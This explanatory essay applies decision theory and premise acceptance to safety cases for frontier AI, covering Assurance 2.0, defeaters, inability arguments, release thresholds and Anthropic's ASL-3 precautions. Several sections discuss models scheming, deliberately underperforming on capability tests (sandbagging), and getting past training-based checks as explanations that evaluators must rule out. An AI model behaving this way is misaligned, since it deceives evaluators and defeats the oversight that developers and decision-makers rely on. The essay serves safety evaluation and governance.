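They should then estimate the threshold for that act, and check that their credence in everything the act relies on is above it. The alternatives they consider should include looking for more evidence. *The Pragmatic Dimension Of Premise Acceptability* (2002) discusses Clarke's rule that people are justified in accepting a claim only if the expected cost of getting more evidence is higher than the expected cost of acting on the claim mistakenly. If you hear what sounds like the tick of your alarm clock, you can get up without checking further, because you will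 lose only a few minutes' rest if you're wrong. A juror in a capital murder trial shouldn't rely on one eyewitness if the court could hear from another.

Clarke's rule needs a qualification, because more evidence is useful only if it might change the decision. Suppose the restaurant that wants a large batch of bread will give the baker time to test the yeast. Without the test, the baker should turn down the deal, since a credence of 0.40 in dead yeast is below the threshold of 0.67. If the yeast doesn't froth, the credence rises to 0.93 and the baker should take the deal. With the test, the baker has a 0.38 chance of taking the deal and earning $200, and a 0.03 chance of taking it because of a misleading result and losing $400. The test is therefore worth $64 to the baker, much more than the cost of the warm water and sugar.

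Finally, they should decide in advance what would make them drop the premise, because an accepted premise stays in a plan until somebody removes it. Suppose the householder's credence in the mouse has risen to 0.85, and they buy the mice-only contract, which they can cancel without charge in the first week. Then they hear scratching in the attic at noon, which is four times as likely if the animal isn't a mouse. Their credence should fall to about 0.59, so they should cancel. Even a noise one and a half times as likely if the animal isn't a mouse would have lowered it to 0.79, just below the threshold. It would help to write "cancel if there are noises in the attic" on the contract the day they sign it, because after a week of thinking about mice they may not recognize the noise as evidence against a mouse.

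## What does an AI safety case ask its reader to infer?

The householder heard the scratching and can look behind the stove, but a company director who must approve an AI system's release has usually seen none of the tests and relies on someone else's written account of them. In nuclear power and aviation, that account is often a safety case. Since about 2024, researchers have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

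*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then receives it. The developer has to specify who will use the system, what safeguards it will have, and what "safe enough" means. In one illustration, "safe enough" means that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The reader should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

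A developer can argue that a system can't cause some harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system wouldn't cause it even if it could. An inability claim is the simplest of these and relies on the kind of inference the householder made. The developer observes that the system failed some tests and concludes that it can't cause the harm.

### From a test score to "no unacceptable risk"

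*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model can't give hackers much help. The argument starts with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until it reaches one that a test can settle.

They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack nobody has seen, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case, and take the system offline if necessary. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an amateur uses the system to find weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the system would make the amateur as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers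 should at least test the easiest scenarios, because a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

Developers can't try this out on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. These are puzzles in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, and they need some of the same skills. The argument then has roughly these levels:

| Claim | What the reader must also grant to get there from the level below |
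|---|---|
| Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer can deal with novel attacks in time |
| The system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks | The developer chose the right scenarios |
| The system can't raise the amateur to the apprentice's level | The tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks |
| The system can't reach the pass mark on the tasks | The developer tested it in the right ways and drew out its full ability |
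| The system scored no higher than an apprentice in a particular evaluation | The developer ran and scored the evaluation correctly |

Some of these steps divide a claim into parts, which Goemans and colleagues call decomposition. Others replace a claim with one that is easier to check, which they call substitution. For example, "the system is bad at finding weaknesses in software" becomes "the system failed a set of tasks that involved finding weaknesses in software". Each step depends on a side-claim like those in the right-hand column.

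Developers can support some side-claims with evidence. For instance, they can set the pass marks by measuring how well amateurs and apprentices do on the tasks with only an internet search to help them. But Goemans and colleagues assume two important side-claims without evidence: that they have thought of everything that makes a task a good proxy, and that they have thought of every important way testers might fail to draw out a model's abilities.

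### Safety cases in 2026

By November 2025, several leading developers had mentioned safety cases in their risk management frameworks. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described adoption as limited and noted that people still disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Engineers designed safety cases for systems that behave predictably and follow a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems are fundamentally different and offers new safety case templates for them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

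In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their outside review of the case, which took about four person-months. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but couldn't tell whether it had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

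Inability arguments also stop working once a model acquires a dangerous ability. Its developer then has to argue from safeguards or from the model's trustworthiness, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

### Assurance 2.0

The 2026 reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems of all kinds. In most safety cases, the lower claims support the higher ones without guaranteeing them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are.

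*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) borrows an example in which a teenager, Jon, wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game. Jon's father asks for an argument that Tim is a safe driver. Jon replies that Tim meets all the legal requirements, has never had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. These facts suggest that Tim is a safe driver but don't guarantee it. To make the step deductive, Jon could add that anyone who meets these four conditions is a safe driver.

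The father has learned nothing new about Tim, but he now knows which claim to question. Bloomfield and Rushby would advise Jon to rely on a separate study of young men's driving that experts have checked, rather than make up the rule himself.

Deduction can't turn an observation into a claim about the world, so evidence has to be assessed in another way. A claim may be probable only because it was probable before the evidence was collected, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much the evidence adds. They also ask whether the evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a team checks its scoring software against an old version of a system whose requirements have since changed. The software might well have passed that check even if it can't score the new version correctly, so passing is little or no evidence that it can.

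When the evidence for a claim passes a threshold of weight, the claim becomes a premise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that the argument then proceeds "as if the premise was true". This looks much like acceptance in Cohen's sense. The reviewers may be only 97 percent confident in the claim, but they treat it as settled for the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how high the threshold should be, presumably because it depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner argued about drugs and belt buckles.

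They do, however, want the finished case to justify belief. Because the developer wants to find the system safe, everyone involved has to search for defeaters. In Jon's argument, a defeater might challenge the claim (Tim drove through a red light yesterday), the evidence (Tim's license is a forgery) or the step between them (Tim has no accidents on his record because he has hardly ever driven). Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer then has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or consciously accept the remaining risk.

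The 2026 reviewers found a defeater for one of DeepMind's central claims, that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that, without anyone having to hide anything, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The search can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. People may still have doubts, but they must have identified them and decided to accept them. An aircraft designer might accept, for example, that a system built to survive two faults could one day suffer three. This standard resembles Leitgeb's requirement that a justified belief should survive whatever the person might learn.

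This standard may be too high for AI. A safety case can only set out existing reasons for thinking a system is safe, and in most engineering those reasons come from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure that would provide such reasons. Without it, developers have to rely heavily on tests.

### Counting the doubts

Engineers who use eliminative argumentation build confidence in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) trace the idea to Francis Bacon and take their measure of confidence from L. Jonathan Cohen, who also distinguished acceptance from belief. If people have identified n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated i of them, Cohen calls i/n the claim's "Baconian" probability.

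Suppose a program has four blocks of code, and the engineers are looking only for errors that would show up every time the faulty block ran. A test runs three of the blocks successfully. Confidence that the program has no such errors is now three out of four, but this doesn't mean 75 percent, because the score doesn't indicate how likely the unchecked block is to contain an error. A score of two out of four also can't be simplified to one out of two, because that would hide one of the two remaining doubts.

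*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, applies this method to the keypad of a medical device. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguous markings, and the logs record no mistakes by users. The paper lists six reasons this evidence might not be enough, such as that the experts saw an out-of-date design. In the example, four of the six have been ruled out, leaving the possibilities that the users were unusual and that they tried the keypad in unusual conditions. On this view, a successful test gives no reason for confidence until someone can say which doubt it removes.

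Baconian confidence suits a person who wants to rely on a claim without believing it, because they can report how much scrutiny the claim has survived without saying that it is probably true. But a director who needs a credence above L/(B + L) can't derive one from a score of "four out of six". The count also gives a far-fetched doubt the same weight as a serious one. Goodenough and colleagues partly agree, and pay more attention to which doubts remain than to the count.

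They also say that they start with a single claim and look for evidence about it, rather than choosing among rival hypotheses as a detective chooses among suspects. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the engineers also rule out a rival explanation of the clean logs, that the users were unusual. Harman required this step of anyone who infers the best explanation.

### Putting a number on a safety case

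Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers might attach probabilities to the claims in their template. Barrett and colleagues tried this using Assurance 2.0. They treated confidence as a degree of belief in the top-level claim and compared it to the reliability of a weather forecaster. If it stays dry on 95 percent of the days when the forecaster says it will, people can be 95 percent confident in the next forecast of a dry day.

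They worked on a small part of the case, the claim that the developer would detect a novel kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. They allow one day to detect the attack, up to five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. These steps and their side-claims make seven components. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, as with the hiker's ten conditions. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative figures, multiplying gave 0.2 and the cautious method gave zero.

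By either method, the developer would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component to be 95 percent confident in the seven-day claim. With 70 independent components, each would need a probability of about 99.93 percent.

Someone also has to supply the figures in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that is now long out of date, to simulate a panel of 50 experts with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The simulated experts estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers, and revised their estimates until they roughly agreed or had completed five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

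The researchers then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. It gave seven of them a probability between 62 and 73 percent, including 66 percent that evaluators under pressure would pick tasks the system does badly on. It gave 19 percent to the other, that a scheming model would get past a check that involves further training. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't good evidence that they are right. The figures also apply to an unfinished template, and the researchers expected developers to deal with most of these doubts.

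Barrett and colleagues concluded that putting numbers on confidence is hard, for several reasons. Some claims are about what people will do, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system within a day. Others concern attacks that nobody has imagined yet. The components aren't independent either, since the same staff and budget may support all of them. Every extra claim also lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough developer can score worse than a careless one.

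That last problem is partly an illusion, because the careless developer relies on the same claims without writing them down. Still, nobody should compare the scores of two safety cases without checking how finely each developer divided the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little trust in the absolute figures and use them mainly to find where a case is weakest. Engineers seem doubtful too. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

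### From "it failed" to "it can't"

The inference to the best explanation comes near the bottom of the cyber case, in the step from "the system scored no higher than an apprentice" to "the system can't do what an apprentice can." The first claim follows directly from the test results if they were recorded correctly, but the second is only one possible explanation of the score.

The 2026 reviewers found this gap in DeepMind's case. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't show expert human stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

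Goemans and colleagues discuss three main alternatives to inability as the explanation for a model failing its tests. The testers may have prompted the model badly or not given it the tools it needed. The model may have underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). Or the tasks may not represent the real activity. A developer following Assurance 2.0 can make the step from failure to inability deductive by adding side-claims that rule out each of these, but the reader still has to compare the explanations to decide whether to grant the side-claims.

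This example of the comparison uses invented numbers. Before any tests, a reviewer gives a 0.60 probability that the model lacks the ability, and divides the remaining 0.40 among three ways the model could have the ability and still fail. The model fails a first set of tests, then fails again when the testers use much stronger prompts.

| Explanation | Before testing | Chance of first failure | After first failure | Chance of second failure | After second failure |
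|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Weak prompting | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Unrepresentative tests | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The reviewer updates as the baker did, and the probability of inability rises to 0.70 after the first failure and 0.83 after the second.

The second failure is stronger evidence than the first that the model lacks the ability. The first was about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it, and the second was about 2.1 times as likely. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to look for evidence that differs from what one already has. If the testers had repeated the first tests with the same prompts, another failure would have been expected and would have added little.

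But deliberate underperformance also becomes more probable, rising from 0.05 to 0.06 and then to 0.07. Inability and deliberate underperformance predict failure equally well, so failing these tests doesn't change their relative probability, and inability remains 12 times as probable. Even if further tests of this kind eliminated the other two explanations, the probability of inability would never rise above 12/13, or about 0.92.

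To do better, the developer needs a test whose likely result depends on which of the two explanations is true. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, or training the model further, on examples of solved tasks. Suppose the model fails again after fine-tuning, and that the probability of this failure was 0.95 if the model lacks the ability, 0.20 if the problem was weak prompting or deliberate underperformance, and 0.60 if the tasks are unrepresentative. The probability of inability then rises to 0.93, and that of deliberate underperformance falls to 0.02. The most likely alternative to inability, at 0.04, is now that the tasks are unrepresentative, and the developer will need different tasks to address it.

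All these figures assume that one of the four explanations is correct. Goemans and colleagues leave assumptions of this kind without evidence. Suppose the reviewer had set aside a probability of 0.10 for "something else", in case the four are a bad lot, and reduced the other four in proportion. Suppose also that each of the first two failures had a probability of 0.7 if "something else" were true. The probability of inability after the second failure would then have been 0.76 instead of 0.83.

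The result also covers only one scenario. If a safety case depends on five independent inability claims, each with a probability of 0.93, the probability that all five are true is only about 0.70.

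## When may a decision-maker act on a safety case without believing it?

Suppose a reviewer tells a company director that there is an 83% chance that a new model cannot help an amateur hacker. That leaves about a one in six chance that it can and the tests missed it. The director may well not believe that the model is harmless, but she still has to decide whether customers can start using it next week.

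One person has written a safety case, another has tested it, and the director is about to rely on it. All three use the same claim for different purposes, so accepting it without believing it may be enough for one of them but not for another.

### The author, the reviewer and the director

A safety case's author asserts its top-level claim, for example that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Park would object that an author who merely accepts this claim misleads readers, who will assume the author believes it. The objection is stronger here than in research, because a director doesn't expect the author to defend claims they doubt, and she may have no other source of information about the model.

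Authors can answer the objection by saying how confident they are and which parts of the argument they trust least. They can then make a top-level claim that they accept without believing. But they should believe what they report about the tests, which the reviewer and the director usually can't repeat.

The reviewer doesn't need to accept the top-level claim. They can check the argument by supposing its premises are true and seeing whether the conclusion follows, then supposing the conclusion is false and looking for what the tests might have missed. Accepting the claim could even interfere with the review, if Soter is right that accepting something for a long time changes how people gather evidence. The reviewer does have to believe the findings they pass on, including the 0.83.

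Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how open and checkable the system card is. A system card is a developer's technical report on a model and its safety tests. The review compares this one with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It does not judge whether the models are safe, so a director who took a good review of this kind as evidence of their safety would be misreading it.

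Safety engineers would call the director the risk owner. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Accepting the risk means considering that the model might help hackers and deciding to go ahead, whereas accepting the claim that it can't would mean leaving that possibility out of her plans. The director should weigh the risk when she chooses what kind of release to allow. Her staff can then assume the model can't help hackers while they carry out that release, instead of reopening the question for every customer.

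People can also agree with a release while doubting the reasoning behind it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under the protections it chose. But he thought the company's process for making such judgments was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

### Does the director understand what she is relying on?

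In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) generalizes a principle from British nuclear regulation that the people who make a decision should understand its risks well enough to decide properly and answer for the result. AI now lets developers produce safety documents faster than anyone can absorb them, and readers may mistake fluent text for understanding. This resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something complicated works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield holds that a persuasive argument the decision-maker poorly understands can be as much of a problem as one without evidence.

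In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check. They adopt Elgin's idea that understanding something includes being able to use it in further reasoning, and they ask for two documents.

Experts write the Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. They must show that the safety argument is coherent and based on evidence, that its simplifications do no harm, and that it either agrees with knowledge from other fields or explains why it doesn't. They also look for what the paper calls pathological coherence, where an argument is coherent only because someone has left out awkward facts or drawn the system's boundary too narrowly.

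The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that she understands enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision rather than a different one. For each of these, she has to demonstrate five capabilities. Applied to the safety argument in the hacking example, they might look like this:

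| Capability | What the director might do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Say why the model's second failure, with stronger prompts, was better evidence than its first |
| Explain | Tell a colleague in finance, without notes, what the test puzzles have to do with real attacks |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if customers could give the model new tools |
| Challenge | Ask whether the model might be failing on purpose |
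| Revise | Say what further evidence would support a wider release |

Nobody expects the director to rerun the tests. She may rely on other people's understanding of some parts of the case, provided she knows what those parts contribute and can say why she trusts the people who wrote them. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. If only the result of a test matters to her decision, she may not need to know how the test works. If her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn more, find good grounds to trust someone else, or decline to decide.

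Barrett and colleagues leave open how far this trust can extend. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. It isn't clear what the chief executive would have to show to justify relying on the whole chain.

This method suits someone who accepts a claim without believing it, because a director with a credence of 0.83 could demonstrate all five capabilities. She might even do better than if she were certain, because she would have more reason to think about how the tests could have gone wrong. But understanding the case doesn't make 0.83 high enough for any particular release.

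### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Every safety case simplifies. Elgin's felicitous falsehoods, such as the ideal gas law, are inaccurate in ways that help people see what matters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish these from useful assumptions, which people adopt in order to reason or decide, whether or not the assumptions are true. By this standard, "the model can't help hackers" is at best a useful assumption. The director doesn't know it is false, and if it is, the error won't help her understand anything.

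Barrett and colleagues tested four simplifications from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- An AI system would need the same kind of stealth as a human to cause harm.
- Oversight that works on people works equally well on AI systems.
- Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, consists of exactly three abilities.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm.

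None of the four claims qualified as a felicitous falsehood. The team recorded three as defeaters because there was too little evidence for them, and a later version of the argument had replaced the fourth. A director who relied on these claims would need a better reason than the fact that every model simplifies, though the result doesn't show that the claims are false.

### Two trials

A team of four, with support from two others, spent 12 weeks trying out the method. In the main trial they played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent (an AI system that writes programs) based on Gemini 2.5.

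The team first considered reusing DeepMind's safety case. But DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that "severe harm" meant more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The DeepMind case also had unresolved defeaters, so the team changed the question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more safety work.

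In their own draft, the team's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for scheming and 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, which add up to the target. But they labeled much of the evidence "to be gathered" and noted that nobody had derived the target or assessed how confident anyone should be that the system met it. The team therefore made a claim they weren't yet in a position to believe, but a careful reader wouldn't be misled.

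A claim like this one can mislead a director who accepts it too quickly. Suppose she is 83% confident that the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, but thinks that otherwise it is 1 in 100. Her overall estimate should be about 1 in 560, nearly 18 times the figure in the claim. If she takes the claim as a premise, she will plan for 1 in 10,000.

In the other trial, which was only a sketch, the team applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. With no particular system to examine, they had to consider a whole category of possible systems and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. They could still identify which parts of the argument had less support.

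For RobotCorp, the team also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding. In one, an expert plants errors in the analysis for the decision-maker to find. In another, the decision-maker explains the argument from memory to someone who doesn't know it, and passes if the listener can repeat it correctly. Nobody took any of the tests, but writing the statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build. One was uneasy because the argument looked so complete, since a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

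The trials are therefore some evidence that writing these documents is useful. We don't yet know whether the tests can distinguish directors who understand a case from those who have memorized it, or whether directors who pass make better decisions.

### What does a credence of 0.83 allow?

The director can now compare her credence with the threshold for each kind of release. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In this table, the gain is what the company and its customers get if the model lacks the ability. The loss is what they and everyone else can expect to lose if the model has the ability, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it.

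| Release | Gain | Loss | Credence needed | Is 0.83 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, to vetted customers | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Broad, to anyone | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | No |
| Any release that risks a catastrophe | 1 | 9,999 | 0.9999 | No |

The evidence and the best explanation are the same in every row. The director may use "the model lacks the ability" as a premise for a restricted release but not for the others.

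Even the restricted release has little room for error. If the reviewer had set aside some probability for explanations nobody had thought of, the credence would have been 0.76, which is barely enough. The release would not pass if it depended on five inability claims, with a 0.70 probability that all five were true, and a mistake about any of them were equally harmful.

More evidence can change the answer. If the model also fails after training on solved examples, the credence rises to 0.93. That is enough to prefer a broad release to no release, but the director also has to compare the broad release with a restricted one. This comparison depends on the size of the gains as well as their ratio to the losses. Suppose a restricted release would gain $10 million or lose $30 million, and a broad one would gain $40 million or lose $360 million. Going from restricted to broad adds $30 million to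 the possible gain and $330 million to the possible loss, so the broad release is better only if the credence is above about 0.92. At 0.93, it is slightly better. At 0.91, it would still be better than no release, but the restricted release would be the best of the three.

The last row is much harder to satisfy. To get from 0.83 to 0.9999, the director would need evidence that is about 2,000 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. For the extra training in the example, that ratio was less than three. Further tests would also be open to ordinary doubts, such as whether someone had mixed up two files of results, and a director can hardly be 99.99 percent sure that nobody did.

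When a mistake could be catastrophic, a safety case that rests on a system's failures in testing won't justify releasing it, even if inability explains those failures very well. The developer would have to reduce the possible loss or find a different kind of evidence.

### Accepting that a model may be dangerous

When she chooses safeguards, the same director may reasonably plan for the opposite possibility, that the model has the ability. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 9 if the model has it. They are worth buying if her credence that it has the ability is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Her credence is 0.17, so she should buy them. If they would prevent only half the loss, the threshold would be about 0.22, and she should look for better safeguards or make the release smaller.

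The director doesn't contradict herself if she allows a restricted release because the model probably lacks the ability and adds safeguards in case the model has it. Mosterín's bridge designer likewise used one traffic figure for the structure and another for the tolls. The director doesn't even need to accept that the model is dangerous, because she can believe that it may be.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous ones, and security measures against theft of the model.

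Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections but "could not rule out the need". The model had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tested. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next, most advanced model in this way because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to find faults in them that would take time to fix. It said it might return to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

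Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company hadn't yet determined to be far enough below it. So the company could act without showing that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, or even thinking it likely.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The protections might be identical. But a company that treats a model as ASL-3 without believing it has reached that threshold still has a reason to keep testing, because it hasn't answered the question, and it can drop the assumption without having been wrong.

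The precaution also didn't settle whether to release the model. For that, Anthropic relied on more reassuring claims, including that the new protections would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that Claude Opus 4 didn't need the stronger ASL-4 protections. An unnecessary safeguard uses some computing power and blocks some harmless requests, but overestimating the safeguards could lead to deaths, so the company needed to be much more confident that they were strong enough.

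Anthropic used comparable wording in a July 2026 system card, writing of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern making known chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the new model had these capabilities. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

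Anthropic also revised its risk assessment in the September card. It had assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, but now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A director can't compare "low" with a threshold, but she can see that the company changed its assessment and why.

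### Do safety cases make bad decisions more likely?

Some critics think writing a safety case damages the author's judgment. A researcher whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this objection and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

The paper replies that engineers use a safety case to collect evidence about risks from the start of development. But it says Greenblatt's complaint fits much of the recent work on frontier AI, where developers tend to write the case after the model is finished, arguing that it is safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, would cite the decisions engineers made throughout the design to prevent crashes, as well as the absence of crashes during testing.

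This weakens a common argument for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have worked in industries such as nuclear power. If AI developers use the name without the methods, we can learn little about AI from the record of those industries. The paper gives an example from a template for cyber risks. The template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks directly with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough.

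A safety case can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Ibrahim Habli, a coauthor of that paper, also defends safety cases, but *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) concedes that they can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. A review found this problem after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The paper also concedes that there is little solid evidence that safety cases work. Industries have mostly adopted them because the idea seems sensible, often after a disaster. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, eight years after a fire at its Windscale site.

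Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is mainly a way of thinking about risk and managing it openly, and that the document is only one result. This fairly describes what good engineers do, but a director who receives only the document can't see the thinking behind it. She can ask its authors which defeaters they found, what they changed as a result, and whether they ever came close to recommending against release. If they changed nothing, she has reason to suspect that they wrote the case to support a decision already made.

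The RobotCorp trial somewhat supports the defenders, because the team initially planned to deploy the agent and ended up asking only for money for more safety work. But RobotCorp had no customers or investors, and nobody on the team could lose a bonus.

Another objection is that companies probably won't produce convincing cases for the most dangerous systems. To make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, a company would have to show that its model isn't scheming, or that it couldn't do serious harm if it were. It would also have to protect the model from the best hackers working for powerful governments. If meeting these requirements takes many years, a company that waits will fall behind its competitors, and even a careful company may decide that it can do more good by continuing to compete. On this view, researchers should spend less time on safety arguments that companies can't complete,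 and more on finding clear evidence of danger and reducing whatever risks they can.

This is a serious objection to relying on safety cases to restrain companies, but it doesn't undermine what a director can learn from one. If nobody can produce an argument that justifies a credence of 0.9999, then a release that needs such an argument fails the test, and she should know that before she approves it. Competition might still be a reason to go ahead, if refusing would make things worse. But she would then be choosing the lesser of two dangers, and shouldn't describe the system as safe.

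Safety engineers try to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping when further improvements would cost grossly more than they were worth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests using this rule for AI as well, since even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe might otherwise seem infinitely bad and rule out every release. A developer can use the rule to decide when more spending is no longer worthwhile, but not to show that the remaining risk is small enough to impose on other people.

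### What should the director write down?

A director who allows the restricted release should record that she is accepting the model's inability for that purpose, and that her credence is 0.83. Otherwise a colleague who finds her signature on the safety case a year later may assume that she believed it. Her record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act covered | Release of this version, with its present tools and safeguards, to 200 vetted organizations for three months |
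| Rivals not excluded | Deliberate underperformance (0.07), unrepresentative tests (0.06), weak prompting (0.04), and causes nobody has thought of |
| Findings that would end acceptance | The model passes a task it had failed, a customer uses it in a real attack, or the credence falls below 0.75 for any other reason |

The first entry limits where the premise can be used. If the sales department wants to open the service to everyone, or engineers want to connect the model to new tools, they will need a new decision. Similarly, the RobotCorp draft covers the agent for only three months, and after any update the agent can't add code to the company's products until someone has retested it. The first entry also limits what the director can tell the public. She can say that the company has released the model to selected customers and explain why, but she isn't entitled to announce that the model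 can't help hackers.

The staff can use the second entry to decide what to look for next. Deliberate underperformance is the most probable rival explanation on the list, so the director should ask for the training on solved examples before anyone proposes a broad release. The list also includes causes nobody has thought of, so the true credence may be closer to 0.76 than to 0.83.

The director needs to write the last entry before the release, while she has no customers to disappoint. Her credence is so close to the 0.75 threshold that a finding only about 1.7 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it would bring her below it. Many findings of that size will look minor, and each will be easy to explain away. She should therefore name someone outside the sales department to track them and give that person the authority to suspend the release.
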